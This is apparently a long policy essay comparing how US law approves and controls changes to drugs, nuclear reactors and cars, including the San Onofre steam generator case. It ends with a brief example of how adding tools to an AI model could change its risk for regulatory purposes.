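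Total deaths do not explain how strict each regime was. Cars killed more Americans every day in 1966 than the elixir killed altogether, yet they did not get the strictest regime. Harm works as an explanation only if it means the damage from a single failure. That fits reactors well, because a reactor accident can contaminate a large area within days and no recall can undo it.

The difference between drugs and cars is smaller. Thalidomide injured thousands of people before anyone recognized the cause, but a badly designed fuel tank can also be in a million cars before investigators find the pattern. Because crashes happen separately, the manufacturer has some chance to repair the remaining cars. The same is true of drugs, though the chance may be poor. Regulators recovered most of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, but patients had already taken about six gallons.

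The best-known official estimate of the damage a reactor accident might do came in 1957, three years after Congress chose licensing. It put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, and it influenced the law that limited the industry's liability. The 1950 formula shows that specialists were already worried before then, but secrecy and government ownership would probably have led to licensing even if the expected damage had been much smaller.

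### Whether users can see the danger

The label on Massengill's elixir listed no ingredient except sulfanilamide. Neither patients nor doctors could recognize the danger, and doctors prescribed the elixir to the vast majority of the people it killed, according to *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, an account by the pharmacy-history institute AIHP. People who live near a reactor can't inspect its cooling system. Both cases seem to support the idea that governments require approval before use when dangers are hidden.

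A car buyer in 1965 could not see what the steering column would do to a driver's chest in a crash. Everyone knew that cars crashed, but few people could tell which cars protected their occupants. Although this danger was hidden from buyers, Congress chose self-certification. Hidden danger is a good reason to regulate a product, since buyers can't protect themselves by choosing carefully, but it gives little guidance on whether an official should approve the product or the maker should certify it.

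### What companies and existing institutions would accept

Time reported in 1966 that carmakers feared above all that officials would start designing cars. Congress rejected their plan for self-policing but took this fear seriously. *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (Rothberg, 1976) quotes a committee report that compared the new standards to a building code, which sets how much weight a wall must bear but lets the builder choose the materials. The Senate's report, quoted in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, called for "the restrained and responsible exercise of Federal authority".

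These passages explain why Congress wanted performance standards, but they don't fully explain why it let manufacturers certify their own compliance. Part of the reason may be that the new agency started without its own research and test facilities and had to issue its first standards within months. Federal law had also already set standards for brake fluid in 1962 and seat belts in 1963, as Rothberg notes, so Congress was extending a familiar method from parts to whole cars.

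Existing institutions also mattered for drugs and reactors. The FDA had been policing medicines for decades before 1938, and it had chemists and physicians who could read a company's tests. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) describes the earlier agency as mainly concerned with confiscating bad products. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's reactor programme before it licensed anyone else's. Power companies had no reactor business to defend, and a licence gave them access to a technology that the law had closed to them.

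Mashaw and Harfst emphasize American legal culture, which they consider suspicious of restrictions imposed before any harm and comfortable with penalties afterwards. They use this mainly to explain what happened to NHTSA after 1966. Courts ruled against the agency in six of its first ten cases about safety standards but supported it in a series of recall cases, and by the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing major rules. The theory is a persuasive explanation of that change, but it can't explain why cars were treated differently in the first place. Drug companies and power companies operated in the same legal culture, and Congress required both to get approval in advance.

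### European cars and American exhaust fumes

European cars undergo the same kinds of crash as American ones and change about as often, yet a European authority must approve each type before sale. The history of European government explains this better than anything about the cars. Several countries already approved vehicle types themselves, and a European directive of 1970 built on their systems so that a car approved in one member state could be sold in the others. The US Congress had no national approval system to preserve and no similar border problem to solve, so it had less reason to create an approval system.

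The number of cars and the pace of change can't have made official approval impossible in the United States, because cars there already need it for emissions. In October 1965, less than a year before it passed the vehicle safety act, the same Congress provided for official certificates that a car met the limits on exhaust fumes. These were in effect optional until 1970, when Congress made them a condition of sale. The EPA has issued them every model year since.

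One possible reason for the difference is that exhaust fumes mostly harm people other than the buyer, who has little reason to pay for a cleaner car. Buyers do have a personal interest in surviving a crash. Another is that California had been testing and certifying exhaust-control devices since the early 1960s, which gave Congress an example to follow. The first reason can't explain why European authorities approve crash protection as well as emissions. The second fits both the United States and Europe, since each government extended a form of approval that officials were already using.

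The difference between approval and self-certification can also shrink in practice. In *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order to recall 1975 cars that had failed later emissions tests, even though the EPA had certified them before sale.

### Which explanations survive

Congress relied on published standards for cars and on individual judgement for drugs and reactors. The best explanation for this difference is how far knowledge carries over from one product to the next. That doesn't explain who checks the product or when, because European authorities and the EPA also use published standards and still require approval before sale. Existing institutions and what the industry would accept better explain those choices. But this second explanation is easy to fit to any outcome, since a historian can nearly always find an earlier institution that resembles the later one.

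The damage a single failure can cause is still a good reason to require approval before a reactor runs, even if it was not Congress's only reason in 1954. The number of products and the visibility of the danger are weaker explanations for the different regimes because neither distinguishes drugs from cars. The disruption a late approval would cause may, however, have helped carmakers resist an approval requirement.

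Three cases can't settle which factors led to the different regimes. Five factors, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the three products cover at most three of them. The factors also overlap, since reactors were at once unfamiliar, few, dangerous and government-owned. A regime can also create the factors that seem to explain it. Carpenter and Ezell note that the law created some of the conditions that make drug approval workable, such as a clearly defined product and a registered trial. A drug may look easier to approve than a car today partly because companies have spent decades preparing drugs for approval. None of the three products was at once poorly understood by its own makers, capable of enormous damage in one failure and changing every few months.

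## How safe is safe enough in each law

None of the three laws requires a product to be free of risk. A drug has to be safe and effective for its stated use, and a reactor has to give the public "adequate protection". A car has to meet the published standards, and its maker must recall it if it has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The laws also differ in what officials may take into account. For example, officials can count a drug's benefits in its favour, but not the electricity a reactor would supply.

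### Showing that a drug is safe

Subsection (d) of *21 U.S.C. § 355* lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse a company's drug, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) repeats the main ones. Three of them concern safety. The FDA must refuse the drug if the company did not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", if the results show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell.

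These grounds put the burden of proof on the company. Suppose an infection kills half the rats in a toxicity study, so nobody can tell whether the drug harmed them. The FDA can refuse to approve the drug because the result is inconclusive, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

The US drug statute doesn't define "safe", and many useful drugs are poisonous. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy made from apricot stones, the Supreme Court reasoned that a drug is unsafe if its possible benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure. The FDA therefore weighs benefits against risks, and since 2012 the statute has required it to use a structured framework to do so.

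The balance of benefit and risk depends on the use. The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, but in 1998 it approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Thalidomide was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but leprosy patients had much more to gain from it than people who wanted a sedative. The FDA doesn't consider a drug's price when it makes this decision.

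### Substantial evidence that a drug works

The company must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect its labelling claims. A drug can pass even if some experts doubt that it works.

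The definition is stricter about the kind of evidence. According to *Adequate and well-controlled studies* in the Code of Federal Regulations, clinical studies are meant to separate the drug's effect from other influences, which is why phase 3 trials need a comparison. In *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973, FindLaw), the Supreme Court explained that the FDA must refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence, or withdraw its approval if it was approved earlier. The Court did not accept doctors' impressions as a substitute for controlled studies.

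Many weak studies together don't meet the standard either. In the dispute behind *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Heckler*, manufacturers defending drugs already on the market called many of the original investigators as witnesses, along with experts who testified that the studies showed the drugs worked. The administrative law judge reviewed the studies one at a time and found none adequate and well controlled. He therefore ruled that the manufacturers had not met their burden of producing evidence, even though nobody had proved the drugs useless.

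### One trial or two

The 1962 definition uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA long took to mean at least two successful trials. According to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, the statute has not required two trials since 1997, when Congress allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, FDA chief medical and scientific officer Vinay Prasad and commissioner Martin Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that this would become the agency's default.

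Before the policy changed, the FDA already approved many drugs on the basis of one pivotal trial, meaning a trial designed to support approval. Eyes On Eyecare's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026) cites an analysis showing that more than half of the new drugs approved in 2020 had only one. Analysts at the bank RBC expected the new policy to be "more evolution than revolution", according to BioSpace's *It’s Official*. Prasad and Makary disagree because they think defaults strongly influence what companies and officials do.

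Prasad and Makary start their statistical argument with a drug that does nothing, which by the usual convention has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work in a trial. Its chance of appearing to work in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. They accept that the second trial gives strong protection if companies test many useless drugs, but argue that companies now understand biology well enough to test mostly promising ones.

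How much protection the second trial adds therefore depends on the share of drugs that work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works:

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
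| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

If half the drugs tested work, few useless ones pass a single trial, and a second trial wrongly rejects 45 good ones. If only a tenth work, a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. Confirmatory evidence would have to screen out 39 of every 40 of these useless drugs to match a second trial.

Prasad and Makary would accept many kinds of confirmation, including animal models, the drug's biological mechanism, results for a related disease and evidence from drugs of the same class. But a company may have chosen to test the drug because its mechanism looked promising. Counting the mechanism again as confirmation would then make the evidence look stronger than it is.

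Prasad and Makary's better argument for requiring only one trial is that two trials can share the same fault, such as comparing the new drug with a treatment doctors no longer use, while reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. A pivotal trial also costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism is unclear, or if the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome or had some other weakness.

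A second trial also exposes more patients to the drug before it goes on sale. If a company tests a drug on 1,500 people instead of 3,000, the chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 falls from about 26 per cent to about 14 per cent. Prasad and Makary write that the FDA is pairing the policy with an effort to collect better data on drugs and devices after approval, so some safety evidence would arrive later.

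Former senior FDA officials also had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The FDA announced it in the journal article rather than on its website, according to Filter's *FDA Drops Drug-Approval Standard From Two Controlled Trials to One*. The agency could make the change this way because the statute already permitted one trial. The legal standard is still substantial evidence, but companies can now expect to meet it with less testing.

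### Adequate protection from reactors

Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure that a reactor will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The company has to persuade the NRC of this before it gets a licence. Congress didn't define the phrase, and in 1990 the commissioners decided they didn't need a general definition. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they said adequate protection should be judged case by case, for each plant and its site. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets the agency's requirements, but the agency can demand more if it learns of a new hazard.

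The main ruling on costs is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It concerned backfits, safety changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. Under a 1985 rule, the agency would order most backfits only if they substantially increased safety and the improvement justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the NRC could never consider costs when ordering a backfit.

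The court divided the NRC's powers into two tiers. The agency must impose whatever adequate protection requires, regardless of cost. Under section 161 of the Act, it may also order safety measures beyond that level, and it may use strict cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to do so. The NRC had accepted that a plant could not avoid an existing adequate-protection requirement because it could not afford to comply, but it wanted to weigh costs when it adopted a new one. The court held that costs were irrelevant both to enforcing existing requirements and to adopting new ones, and it struck down the rule.

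Suppose new research shows that a type of pump fails in moderate earthquakes, and replacing it would cost each plant $300 million. If the NRC decides that a plant with the old pump doesn't adequately protect the public, the plant must replace the pump or shut down. If the NRC decides that the plant is already safe enough, it has to ask whether the extra safety is worth $300 million.

The adequate-protection standard also leaves out the reactor's benefits. The court quoted *Maine Yankee*, a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that a plant is "no safer because it is needed". A region short of electricity therefore gets the same protection as one with plenty. But the court added that adequate protection almost certainly doesn't mean zero risk, so the NRC has to decide how much risk to accept.

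One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join the majority's discussion of adequate protection, which he thought unnecessary because the two sides agreed about the scope of section 182(a). The NRC nevertheless adopted the majority's view. The NRC says its amended rule of 1988 excludes costs from consideration when the agency defines, redefines or ensures adequate protection, and when it enforces existing requirements. The D.C. Circuit upheld the amended rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

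The ban on considering costs is weak because the NRC decides what counts as adequate protection. Commissioners who worry about an expensive measure could conclude that existing plants already provide adequate protection, then reject the measure because of its cost. A court would have trouble establishing that cost had influenced that conclusion.

### The 1986 safety goals

The accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to say more plainly how much risk it was willing to accept. Its 1986 policy statement set two general goals: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. The NRC measures progress with two numerical objectives:

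- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these objectives into annual limits of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. The prompt death limit is based on other accidents killing about 5 people in 10,000 each year. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a major release, and such a release would kill one in twenty people living within a mile, the annual risk to an average neighbour is 0.00001 × 0.05, or 5 in 10 million, which equals the limit. If 200,000 people live within ten miles,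 the cancer limit allows 0.4 expected deaths a year, compared with about 400 cancer deaths from other causes.

Engineers find it easier to estimate damage to a reactor than deaths among its neighbours, so the NRC also uses a benchmark of one serious core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If all 95 American reactors just met that benchmark, the country could expect about one such accident a century. Most core-damage accidents would not kill anyone nearby, since the containment building should hold in the radioactive material, as it largely did at Three Mile Island.

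The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether a proposed backfit would improve safety enough to be worth considering. The goals are not conditions of a licence. The policy statement warned against making them the sole basis for a licensing decision, and in 1990 the commissioners judged the risk estimates too uncertain to use as licensing standards. The plants they had reviewed appeared to do better than the goals.

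The numerical objectives also set no limits on total deaths or contaminated land, two of the worst effects of a nuclear accident. They measure the risk to an average person, so a reactor near a city and one in a desert can score the same even though an accident near the city would kill far more people. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed limits on total deaths, with extra weight for accidents that killed many people at once. NRC staff raised the lack of a goal for contaminated land in 1997 and 2000, citing Chernobyl, and the agency considered it again after Fukushima. In 2013 the commissioners decided to update their guidance on economic consequences but did not add a goal for contaminated land.

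### The NRC's current rewrite

Only Congress can replace the adequate-protection standard, so the NRC's current rewrite of its rules leaves it in place. The 1986 policy statement was also unchanged in mid-2025. The new rules mainly change how companies show they meet the standard.

Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route, relies partly on fixed limits. For the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. That is about forty times the radiation an average American receives in a year. For other events, the company proposes its own risk measures and could use the 1986 numbers. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed a proposal on health objectives before finishing the rule.

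The clearest loosening in Part 53 concerns the protection a plant must give beyond the fixed limits. Campbell notes that the proposed version would have required operators to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when already within the limits. The final version requires a programme to control and monitor radioactive releases but omits that phrase. The NRC considered its general radiation rules sufficient, although it must reconsider how those rules use that principle under Executive Order 14300.

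### Two tests for cars

Federal law sets one test for vehicle safety standards and another for defects. A standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. If a manufacturer challenges a standard in court, NHTSA has to show that the standard meets this test.

In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), an airbag case, the Sixth Circuit held that a standard could be practicable even if it required technology that manufacturers had not yet perfected. To be objective, however, a standard had to rest on instrument readings from a repeatable test, and NHTSA had specified its dummies too loosely for its test to be repeatable. In another airbag case, in 1983, the Supreme Court accepted that NHTSA should consider costs as well as benefits, while treating safety as the most important factor.

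A manufacturer must exercise reasonable care in certifying its car, but the standards don't measure the car's overall safety. A car with a head injury score of 710 fails a test with a limit of 700, even if its brakes make it less likely to crash than cars that pass.

The test for defects is broader. A manufacturer must recall a car with a defect related to motor vehicle safety, which the statute defines in terms of protecting people from unreasonable risks of accidents, death and injury. *United States v. General Motors* (1975), known as the Wheels case, explains what the government has to prove if the manufacturer refuses to recall the car. The wheels on some GM pickup trucks had broken, and GM blamed owners who overloaded the trucks, often with heavy campers.

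The D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes ordinary abuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen, so GM could not win merely by showing that owners had overloaded their vehicles. Failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count. The government has to show the failures, and if the manufacturer blames abuse it couldn't have foreseen, it has to prove that.

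A significant number of failures need not be a large percentage. The court compared the part's failure rate with that of similar parts and considered how important the part was to safe driving, so relatively few broken wheels could count as significant. A wheel that breaks at speed is plainly dangerous, so the hard question was whether the wheels were defective. The same court dealt more directly with unreasonable risk in a 1977 case about steering arms on old Cadillacs. It found the risk unreasonable even though the arms usually broke at low speed and had caused few injuries.

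### The same fatal risk under three laws

Suppose a product kills one in every 100,000 of its users each year and everyone accepts that figure. With a million users, it causes ten deaths a year.

The FDA would probably approve a drug that kills ten in every million patients a year if it halved the death rate from a disease that kills one patient in 1,000 a year, because it would prevent 500 deaths per million patients. The company would need substantial evidence of that benefit. The FDA would probably refuse a drug with the same risk if it only relieved hay fever and other hay fever drugs worked as well without killing anyone, even if it cost less than they did.

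A reactor's risk falls mainly on people who live nearby, whether or not they use its electricity. An annual risk of one in 100,000 is 20 times the 1986 goals' limit for prompt death from an accident and five times their limit for fatal cancer. A company would have great difficulty persuading the NRC to license a new reactor with that risk, although exceeding the goals wouldn't automatically rule out a license. The company couldn't justify the risk by arguing that the region needed the power. If the NRC found that adequate protection required a filter, the company would have to install it whether it cost $20 million or $200 million.

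The price would matter if the plant already had a licence and the NRC considered it adequately safe without the filter. Suppose 10,000 people live nearby, so the risk amounts to one death every ten years. Over 40 years, a filter that removed the risk would prevent four deaths. If officials valued preventing each death at $13 million, close to the Department of Transportation's recent figure, the benefit would be $52 million before discounting benefits in later years. The NRC could then justify requiring the $20 million filter, provided it substantially increased safety, but not the $200 million one.

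For a car, the answer depends first on whether a standard covers the danger. If the ten deaths come from a feature that no standard tests, the manufacturer can lawfully certify and sell the car, but if they come from a fuel tank that leaks more than its standard allows, the car is illegal. To act on the untested feature, NHTSA must either write a new standard, which would involve weighing the cost, or prove a safety defect.

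The number of deaths wouldn't decide the defect case by itself. Road crashes of all kinds kill roughly one American in 9,000 each year, so the imaginary car raises that risk by about a tenth. NHTSA would have a strong case for a recall if the ten deaths were caused by steering that suddenly locks, but it would struggle to identify a defect if they happened because the car is small and light and protects its occupants poorly when a truck hits it.

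Companies and regulators seldom know a risk this precisely. If the best studies estimate it at anywhere between one in a million and one in 10,000, the FDA could refuse the drug for lack of information, and the NRC could refuse the reactor a licence for lack of reasonable assurance. The car could stay on sale until NHTSA had enough evidence to prove a violation or a defect.

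## When a change to an approved product needs fresh permission

Reactors, drugs and cars change after they enter use. A utility replaces a worn pump, a drug company moves production to a new factory, and a carmaker rewrites its braking software. Change control determines which of these changes need fresh permission.

Regulators sort changes to an approved product by how much they might matter. If every change reopened the whole review, a utility might keep an inferior valve for years because the paperwork for a better one would cost more than the valve. But without any further review, a company could win approval for one product and, through many small changes, end up selling another. The company usually sorts the changes first, because it knows about them before anyone else. Even a strict approval regime therefore relies on some self-assessment once a product is in use.

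### Reactor changes under section 50.59

The final safety analysis report supporting a reactor's licence includes calculations showing that the plant can withstand certain accidents. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) requires a utility to compare a proposed change with the latest version of that report.

The utility first screens the proposal for whether the work would affect one of the plant's design functions, the way operators perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Replacing a pump with an identical one is maintenance and needs no further evaluation, but installing a pump with different characteristics may. Utilities screen about 475 proposals per reactor each year and fully evaluate about five, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59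 Process* (2014).

A utility always needs a licence amendment to alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
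4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

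The last criterion stops a utility from changing its calculation method to get a more convenient answer. The utility may adjust part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application.

An amendment requires public notice, a chance for opponents to request a hearing, and a written safety evaluation by NRC staff. If the change meets none of the criteria, the utility can go ahead. It must keep a written explanation of its decision and send the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months.

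The NRC (1999) introduced the allowance for minimal increases to settle long-running disagreements about the older rule, which required approval for any possible increase in the probability or consequences of an accident. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000, an increase in radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the dose the utility has calculated for an accident and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25, a change may add up to 2 rem without an amendment.

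The new figure then becomes the baseline, so the next change may add another 1.8 rem. Ten such changes would bring the dose to about 18 rem. The dose can't pass the limit this way, and lower ceilings apply to some accidents. But a utility could use up much of its original safety margin without NRC approval for any of the changes. Medical devices can drift in a similar way through a chain of 510(k) clearances, but the FDA decides on each submission.

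### The steam generators at San Onofre

The best-known dispute over section 50.59 concerns the San Onofre plant in southern California. Each of its two working reactors had two steam generators, which were heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled a separate supply of water around the tubes. By the early 2000s the original generators were wearing out. The plant's operator, Southern California Edison, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to make new ones and expected the project to cost about $680 million.

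The replacements were the same height as the originals, but each was 23.6 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, with newly designed bars to stop the tubes vibrating. Edison concluded that it needed amendments only for related changes to the technical specifications, such as the criteria for inspecting tubes. This was normal practice. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under section 50.59, and only six had done so after an amendment. In 2009, NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation in a routine sample of 35 items and found nothing wrong.

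On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a steam generator tube in Unit 3 leaked and Edison shut the reactor down. The leak released very little radioactivity, but Edison found that more than a hundred tubes had worn against each other. Eight failed pressure tests, so they might have burst in some accidents. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) traces the damage to a design error. The designers had underestimated how severe the flow of steam and water past the tubes would be, and this flow made the U-shaped tops of the tubes vibrate into one another.

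Edison proposed to run Unit 2, which had less of this wear, at 70 per cent power at most for up to 150 days before inspecting it again. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC's review of the restart amounted to a licence amendment, which would give the public a right to request a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013. In June Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently, and the commissioners later vacated the board's decision as moot.

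### Disagreement inside the NRC

The NRC (2012) told Congress soon after the leak that Edison's evaluation matched past practice. Dapas and colleagues, senior NRC officials, later concluded that the rule, section 50.59, was adequate. In their view, it determines whether the NRC must review a change, while separate quality-assurance rules require the utility to check that the design works. The NRC found that Edison had broken those quality-assurance rules, and rated the violation at Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance.

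The NRC found only a minor violation of section 50.59. Edison had switched stress-analysis programs and treated the switch as a revision of its existing method, so it never explained whether the NRC had approved the new program for calculating stresses in the tubes.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General was more critical. It found that Edison's screening had left out at least 14 changes to methods of evaluation, and that the 2009 inspectors had missed this and other weaknesses. When inspectors reconsidered the software in 2012, they accepted examples of its use in "similar" applications, although the regulation requires approval for the "intended" application. The regional office later cited the NRC's approval of the software at another plant, Comanche Peak. The inspector general still saw no assurance that the NRC had been right in 2009 to conclude that Edison needed no amendment.

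Officials told the inspector general different things. A former deputy head of the regional office thought that Edison should have requested an amendment and that the NRC would have rejected the design. The deputy head at the time of the inquiry doubted that a review would have caught the error, because the NRC might have accepted the result of Edison's model without finding the mistake in the model. The acting head of the reactor office said he could not tell whether Edison had needed an amendment because the record had gaps.

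In October 2015, the NRC's director of reactor regulation turned down a petition from Friends of the Earth. The *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* found that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with section 50.59.

That may be a fair reading of the rule, but the rule still has a weakness. A utility uses its own calculations to judge whether a change makes a malfunction more likely, so if they are wrong, it can honestly report that none of the criteria applies. Nobody can know whether NRC reviewers would have found the mistake, but an amendment would have put the design before people who worked for neither Edison nor Mitsubishi. The NRC staff saw no need for a rule requiring review of any redesigned major component, though such a rule would have applied regardless of the faulty calculation.

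The inspector general also found that the NRC was slow to check whether utilities' safety reports were up to date. Of 21 recent updates in two NRC branches, project managers had reviewed five within the agency's 90-day limit and nine after more than a year. The former deputy head said San Onofre's report omitted many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. Comparing a new change with an outdated report may show little about how the change would affect the actual plant.

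### Changes to an approved drug

A drug company must tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in its approved application, except variations the application already allows. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the timing of this notice depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness.

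| Type of notice | When the company may sell the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | After the FDA approves the change | A new sterilization method that may affect sterility |
| Supplement for changes effective in 30 days | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA objects | For a protein drug, equipment of a different design that leaves the process unchanged |
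| Supplement for changes effective at once | As soon as the FDA receives it | A stronger warning based on new evidence of a side effect |
| Annual report | Before telling the FDA | Removing an ingredient that only affects colour |

The company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before selling the drug made with it, even if it only has to mention the change in an annual report. For a 30-day change, the FDA can stop the company by replying within 30 days that the change needs approval first or that information is missing. If the FDA doesn't reply, the company may start distributing the changed drug, but the FDA can still reject the supplement later and order the company to stop.

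Drug companies can strengthen most warnings without waiting for FDA approval, because a delay would leave doctors uninformed. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court relied on this rule when it upheld a damages award to a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA's approval of the old label did not protect the manufacturer from liability, because the company could have strengthened the warning itself.

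The drug rules rely less than section 50.59 on the company's own estimate of risk, because they list specific kinds of change that need approval. A company that switches to a new cell line to make a protein drug must wait for FDA approval even if its tests suggest the product has improved. If the NRC had a similar list that included steam generators, Edison would have needed approval no matter how good its calculations looked.

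Drug companies can also ask the FDA to approve a protocol in advance. The protocol specifies a type of manufacturing change, the tests the company will run and the results it must achieve. Once the FDA approves it, the company may be able to report later changes of that type in a less demanding category.

### Advance plans for AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA has extended this idea to medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer of a device with 510(k) clearance normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its model every few months could spend much of the year waiting for clearance. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

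The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that each plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

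The device must keep its intended use, so a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans can't let the manufacturer turn it into software that diagnoses tumours. If the new version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The details of the tests matter a great deal because the FDA won't look at each update. Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer release a retrained version of its stroke software if it detects at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a set of 200 scans that each show one. A version with a true detection rate of 87 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and tests each on a different set, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 70 per cent. A good plan would therefore use more scans or a higher pass mark, and limit the number of attempts.

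These plans are still uncommon. By 2025 the FDA appears to have authorized them for dozens of AI-enabled devices, out of more than a thousand on its public list. They suit a company that already knows how it will improve its product, such as by adding images from another brand of scanner, but are much less useful for improvements nobody has thought of yet.

### Cars that change on the road

A carmaker has no federal safety approval to amend, so if it changes a part halfway through a model year, it certifies the new cars itself as before. The certificate covers each car as manufactured, but not software that the carmaker installs a year later.

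Many manufacturers can now update their cars' software over a mobile or home internet connection. Federal law forbids them from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires, so an update that switched off the brake lights would be illegal. But no federal official has to approve updates first, and much of a modern car's software controls things that no standard covers.

In October 2025 Stellantis sent an update to some plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers, and owners reported that their cars lost power, in some cases while they were driving. The company stopped the update and sent another to fix the problem. An official review might have caught the fault before it reached the road, but requiring one for every update could also have delayed the repair. A regulator could avoid this delay by letting companies release urgent safety fixes immediately and report them at the same time,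 much as drug companies do with warnings. When an American carmaker uses an update to correct a safety defect, the repair legally counts as a recall even if the car never goes to a garage.

Under UN Regulation No. 156, which is part of Europe's type-approval system, a manufacturer must have an approved process for managing updates and must work out whether each one affects a feature that the authorities have approved. If an update would make the approval inaccurate, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update.

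### The same AI update under each method

Suppose a developer's model can only exchange text with users, and a regulator has accepted this version as a product it can meaningfully assess. The developer then connects a tool that lets the model run programs and use the internet, without changing the model's weights.

The update could still make the model much more dangerous. Suppose 2 per cent of the model's attempts at a certain kind of attack program work, and most users can't tell which. With the tool, the model can test each attempt and try again if it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A rule that covered only changes to the weights would not apply to this update. Bills that apply to a "substantial modification" of a model therefore need to specify whether adding a tool counts as one.

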